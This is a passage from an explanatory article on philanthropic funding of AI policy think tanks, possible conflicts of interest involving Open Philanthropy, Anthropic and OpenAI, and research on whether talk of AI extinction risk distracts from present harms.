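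Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), said that many of its grantees on AI policy "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". The funder's own interests have also widened. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, mainly in poorer countries. In a 2025 letter, the chief executive acknowledged the danger of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". But the organisation now also sees it as part of its job to create groups it thinks should exist, which gives it more influence over what people study.

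A donor can also find people who already agree with it instead of persuading anyone. Alstott was already circulating his licensing proposal in April 2023, when Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant to RAND, so the grant probably didn't give him the idea. It could still have given him more time and colleagues to develop the proposal.

### A community that trains its own experts

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines how people come to hold these views. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. The paper analyses four places where the AI safety community develops these habits: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged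 into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student may read a book about superintelligence in a university club, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company and then write for the forums that first persuaded them.

Members of the community then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, which helps explain how a small field could supply so many of Washington's experts. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors took his foundation's grants to get out of a semester's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind them. The foundation collapsed with his exchange in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

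Ahmed also said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest hiding or playing down a project's link to effective altruism. That is a good reason to ask for better disclosure, but it isn't evidence about memos from RAND or CSET. The study deliberately left out other communities, so it can't show that AI safety researchers are more insular than, say, economists or the AI ethics researchers who criticise them. Agreement among people who share a culture is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached their views separately, though a shared culture doesn't make a belief false.

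### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Some critics suspect a financial motive. In 2016 OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and a year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's four-member board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, from September to December 2023.

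Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to Horizon fellows working on laws that could affect companies tied to their funder. Senator Cruz made a similar complaint in 2024. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies or choose the offices where fellows work. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it didn't expect any particular worldview.

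Levine said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. He said the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Hiday described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" and said RAND had reviewed his seat for conflicts of interest. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charitable organisation.

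The transfer largely undercuts the charge that Moskovitz wanted to get richer. But a charity that owns part of an AI company has more to give away if the company does well. Coefficient Giving also expects the AI boom to bring "a surge of new philanthropy". People who want to slow the AI industry may therefore depend on money the industry has made, even if nobody profits personally.

Company interests don't easily explain the policies, because the companies disagreed. OpenAI's Altman favoured licensing and Anthropic's Clark opposed it, while Anthropic wanted stronger chip controls and OpenAI looser ones. A think tank that supported both licensing and chip controls would have disappointed Anthropic on the first and OpenAI on the second. It might still have helped both by directing officials towards rules that large companies could afford.

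### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji of Berkeley called the focus on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that it would steer lawmakers away from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also objected to licensing because she was worried about market power. Congress might not deal with everything because, as Venkatasubramanian put it, "There's a sense that we get one shot". If lawmakers legislate on extinction risk first, they may not return to discrimination.

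Hiday replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Baker pointed out that some CSET researchers concentrate on real-world harms, and Levine's remark about grantees who don't share Open Philanthropy's worries also applies here. These replies show that think tanks can study both catastrophic risks and AI's other effects, but not that a senator with only an afternoon to spend on AI will do the same.

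*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. Critics claim, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. This supports their conclusion only if the hype exists, the talk caused it, and the extra investment makes people neglect present harms. Each step could fail. Excitement about useful products might explain the investment, and more investment might lead people to pay closer attention to what AI is already doing.

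The best measurement so far is from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's dangers.

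Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still considered more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). But the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a 0.11-point change in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

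*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Reading five headlines is very different from spending a year on a Senate committee, which can hold only so many hearings even if each member can worry about two things at once.

The evidence from government is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that concern about extinction displaced all other concerns. Most of Biden's 2023 order dealt with other matters, including civil rights and consumer protection. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan largely neglected privacy and high-risk uses, but the administration was hardly preoccupied with extinction, and its opposition to regulation seems a better explanation. Raji's worry about market power is also less serious for reporting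 rules than for licences, because California's and New York's laws include revenue thresholds.

Even if attention did move, people would disagree about whether that was bad. *Big bang, low bar* challenges a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. People who accept Carlsmith's estimate may think that officials spend far too little time on extinction, while those who consider the estimate invented will resent any time officials spend on the subject.

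In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) trace such disagreements to "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that affect which policies seem possible. They compare three manifestos by their vision of the future, social values, view of science, and belief in people's ability to change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity and wants strict international limits or a halt. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse it.

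Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three traditions treat AI's path as largely fixed, which narrows the choices officials consider. That claim doesn't fit the third manifesto well, because by their own account it presents AI as something people can reshape or reject. Because they use only one text per group, they also can't show how any government came to adopt a policy. Their comparison is most useful for showing how far RAND and CSET are from the position critics often attribute to their donor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an "off switch", while Alstott asked for reports, security and outside tests.

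### What would settle the argument

If Open Philanthropy's views determine which questions think tanks study, its grantees should work more on its preferred subjects after a large grant, even if their conclusions remain varied. A list of the projects that Matheny turned down would also help test this. If ties to AI companies matter, grantees should be less likely to make proposals that would be especially costly for Anthropic than think tanks that share their fears but take no money from Anthropic's investors.

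Researchers could test for distraction by comparing congressional offices that took a Horizon fellow with similar offices that wanted one and didn't get one. They could count each office's bills and hearing questions on catastrophic risk, privacy and discrimination before and after the placements. If the fellows' offices did more on catastrophic risk and no less on privacy, Raji's fear would look exaggerated. If their work on privacy fell, she would have the institutional evidence that surveys can't provide. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows probably prefer offices that already care about their subject.

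### Money from industry and government

Private money in AI policy is not new. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes the influence of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence while holding investments in AI companies, including a defence contractor. Its other members included Matheny and executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission recommended large increases in federal spending on AI, from which the executives' companies could profit. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation also indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. Winters works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and had to sue the commission to open its meetings and records.

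Schmidt's conflict of interest is more direct than Moskovitz's, because the commission's advice could raise the value of investments he still owned. AI companies have also begun funding people who might criticise them. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, so the recipients may spend them as freely as Matheny spent his. If Open Philanthropy's gifts might influence RAND, these grants might influence their recipients too.

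RAND's largest source of money is the government. The data company Impala puts government grants at more than 70 per cent of RAND's revenue in 2024. Government sponsors also choose questions, usually more openly than a donor who leaves the choice to RAND's president. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, paid RAND to assess catastrophic risks because Congress had required the assessment. Good Ventures is by far the largest private donor. Tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show that it gave $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, out of the $50 million RAND received from all grantmakers between 2020 and 2024.

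Open Philanthropy is unusual in how many parts of the process it has funded, including think tanks that write proposals and fellows in the offices that receive them. Its staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose estimates of training compute help people judge the thresholds. A senator who hears the same advice from RAND, CSET and IAPS may reasonably think that three independent organisations agree. If each memo named its author's main donors on the first page, the senator could decide how much weight to give that agreement.
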